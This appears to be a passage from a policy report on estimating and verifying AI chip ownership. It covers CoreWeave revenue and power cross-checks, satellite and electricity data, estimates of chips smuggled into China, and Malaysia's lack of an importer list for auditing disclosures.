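Google's share is about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). CoreWeave's range is much narrower because the company does little besides renting out AI chips and has published a lot about them. At the end of 2024 it disclosed 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity. For 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated the missing figures by assuming that CoreWeave bought chip models in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China, according to the *Methodology* for its ownership database.

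Epoch AI tested the estimate in two ways. CoreWeave's chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 if the older ones rented for $2 an hour, the newer ones for $3, and 80% of hours were sold. CoreWeave actually earned $5.1 billion. The second test used the ratio of compute to power at a Texas data centre that OpenAI uses, and gave 734,000 H100-equivalents in operation, against Epoch AI's estimate of 781,000. The difference is 6%, but 734,000 lies outside the stated 90% range of 758,000 to 805,000. The range is probably too narrow, because it doesn't allow for CoreWeave buying a different mix of chips.

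Officials could use the revenue test on any cloud provider that files reports. A provider with 100,000 H100s, renting them out 80% of the time at $2 an hour, should earn about $350 million a quarter. The estimate is sensitive to the rental price, which rose by about 30% in early 2026. At $2.60 an hour, the same revenue implies only 77,000 chips, so officials should also ask each provider for its average price.

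Accounts contain much less information about the largest owners. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft publish their capital spending but don't say how much goes on AI chips, and Amazon's total includes warehouses. Epoch AI could still catch some implausible figures. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue at about 11% in 2024. Using the same share for 2025 would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a smaller part of Meta's spending in a year of rapid AI investment, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. That is a reasonable guess, but Meta could give the actual figure, and compulsory reporting would replace such assumptions for all four companies.

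Outside estimates of who uses the chips are even weaker. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. Rented compute is sometimes easier to estimate. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and an estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 was broadly similar. But few customers publish either figure. Outside checks can therefore reveal a coverage gap more easily than an attribution error, which officials have to look for in the records of providers and customers.

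### Satellite images and electricity

Large data centres are hard to hide because researchers can find them in satellite images and building permits. Researchers can also estimate their power capacity. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute this way, at only 86 sites.

This would help officials find a large owner who hadn't filed, but it would do little to locate the invented country's 150,000 missing chips, which sit in small server rooms and in parts of shared buildings. An image of a colocation centre doesn't show how many tenants it has or who uses the machines. Pilz and colleagues point out that customers can use an AI supercomputer through the cloud from another country.

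Coverage also varies by country. In a comparison of computing clusters, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data include only verified systems and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce. Country rankings based on such data partly reflect how open each country is about its computing infrastructure.

Every site needs electricity, so officials can check reported compute against power demand, but they need to know the chip models to estimate a chip count. At Epoch AI's allowance of 1,472 watts for each H100 and about 2,080 for each B200, the 490 megawatts that CoreWeave added in 2025 could run about 333,000 H100s or 236,000 B200s.

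Analysts deal with this by assuming a mix of chips. In an example from Epoch AI, a company adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sells equal numbers of two chips, one needing 1,500 watts and the other 1,000. The company probably bought 40,000 of each, with the 1,500-watt chips accounting for 60 of the 100 megawatts. The method works tolerably for a company whose purchases match the market, but it would fail for a site full of older, second-hand chips.

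The power draw per chip is uncertain even when everyone knows the chip model. An H100 server draws about 1,275 watts per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment such as networking. The invented country's million H100s would draw about 1.47 gigawatts. If officials divided that by the server figure alone, they would estimate 1,155,000 chips, and the apparent gap would double to about 305,000. Cooling, ordinary servers and idle chips add further errors.

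Electricity data are more useful for picking out reports that need a closer look. A site that draws 100 megawatts and reports 1,000 chips may be doing other work, or it may have tenants who haven't filed. Officials would have to visit to find out.

### Smuggled chips

When chips are smuggled out of a country, its import records overstate its stock, as in the invented country. The country where they arrive has no official record of them, so an outside estimate based on legal sales is too low and understates the coverage gap.

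China is the largest example. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about 3% of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

One of Epoch AI's two estimates of smuggled compute starts from indictments and press investigations of chips that went missing outside China, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and chips imported by the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of these. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI then allowed for undiscovered cases by assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light,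 with a central value of 25% based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any discount for false allegations, the known cases would imply a total of about 350,000 at 80% and about 2.8 million at 10%. With such a discount, the central estimate was about 530,000.

The other estimate starts from the market inside China, where reporters have found dozens of dealers. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. This gave about 700,000 chips.

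Earlier estimates were of similar magnitude. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS (2025) calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable". An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated the total through the end of 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents.

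The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built its estimate on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled its dealer-based estimate on the CNAS method. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three are wrong in the same direction. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs identity checks on customers, or something similar, to know how buyers get round its controls.

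Public records give only a lower bound on the number of diverted chips. A study by C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, covered six months of government records and counted only chips that documents and trade data mention explicitly. C4ADS concludes that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume of diverted chips".

### Trade records and the list Malaysia lacks

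Trade statistics allow one more check, because the exporting and importing countries usually both record a shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This check resembles the comparison that exposed custodial bias in securities statistics and has a similar limit, since it can reveal a discrepancy but cannot identify the company responsible. The figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a free-trade zone.

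Epoch AI has used customs and production records to estimate where the world's AI chips went. Since 2022, about 72% of the compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

Such records are usually in dollars. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware. That would buy about 53,500 chips in H100 servers at about $35,000 a chip, or about 41,600 chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks at about $45,000 a chip, with almost twice the total compute. The export figure also includes ordinary computers, so the true number of AI chips was probably lower than either estimate.

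Malaysia therefore needs names and quantities that it doesn't have. In March 2025, the United States was already asking it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and then trade minister Zafrul Aziz said he had set up a task force with the digital minister, according to Fortune (2025). Twenty months later, his successor, Johari, was asking Washington for a list of the importers. The government and its customs officers want the list to enter the buyers in a public registry and check whether the machines later leave the country, according to The Straits Times.

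Under the planned disclosure law, data centre operators would report to Malaysia what they have. Without a list of buyers, the government would have nothing to compare those reports with, and it would not notice an importer that filed no report because its chips never went into a data centre. A useful list would name the companies that received the finished servers, with the chip model and quantity for each. A list of Nvidia's direct customers would mostly name server makers and distributors, many of them outside Malaysia.

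The Megaspeed case shows what such a comparison could find. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the machines at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Some of the other 50,000 may have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them went to China.

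Under a disclosure law, Megaspeed might have reported 86,000 chips, which would have been the right number for a statistic of installed compute. Only a comparison with the import figure would have revealed that 50,000 chips were unaccounted for. If officials had used the import figure to measure compute, they would have overstated Megaspeed's holdings by more than half. Somebody has to look for the missing chips to decide which figure to use, and Tom's Hardware concludes that reliable verification would take physical inventory audits or some way of tracking individual chips.
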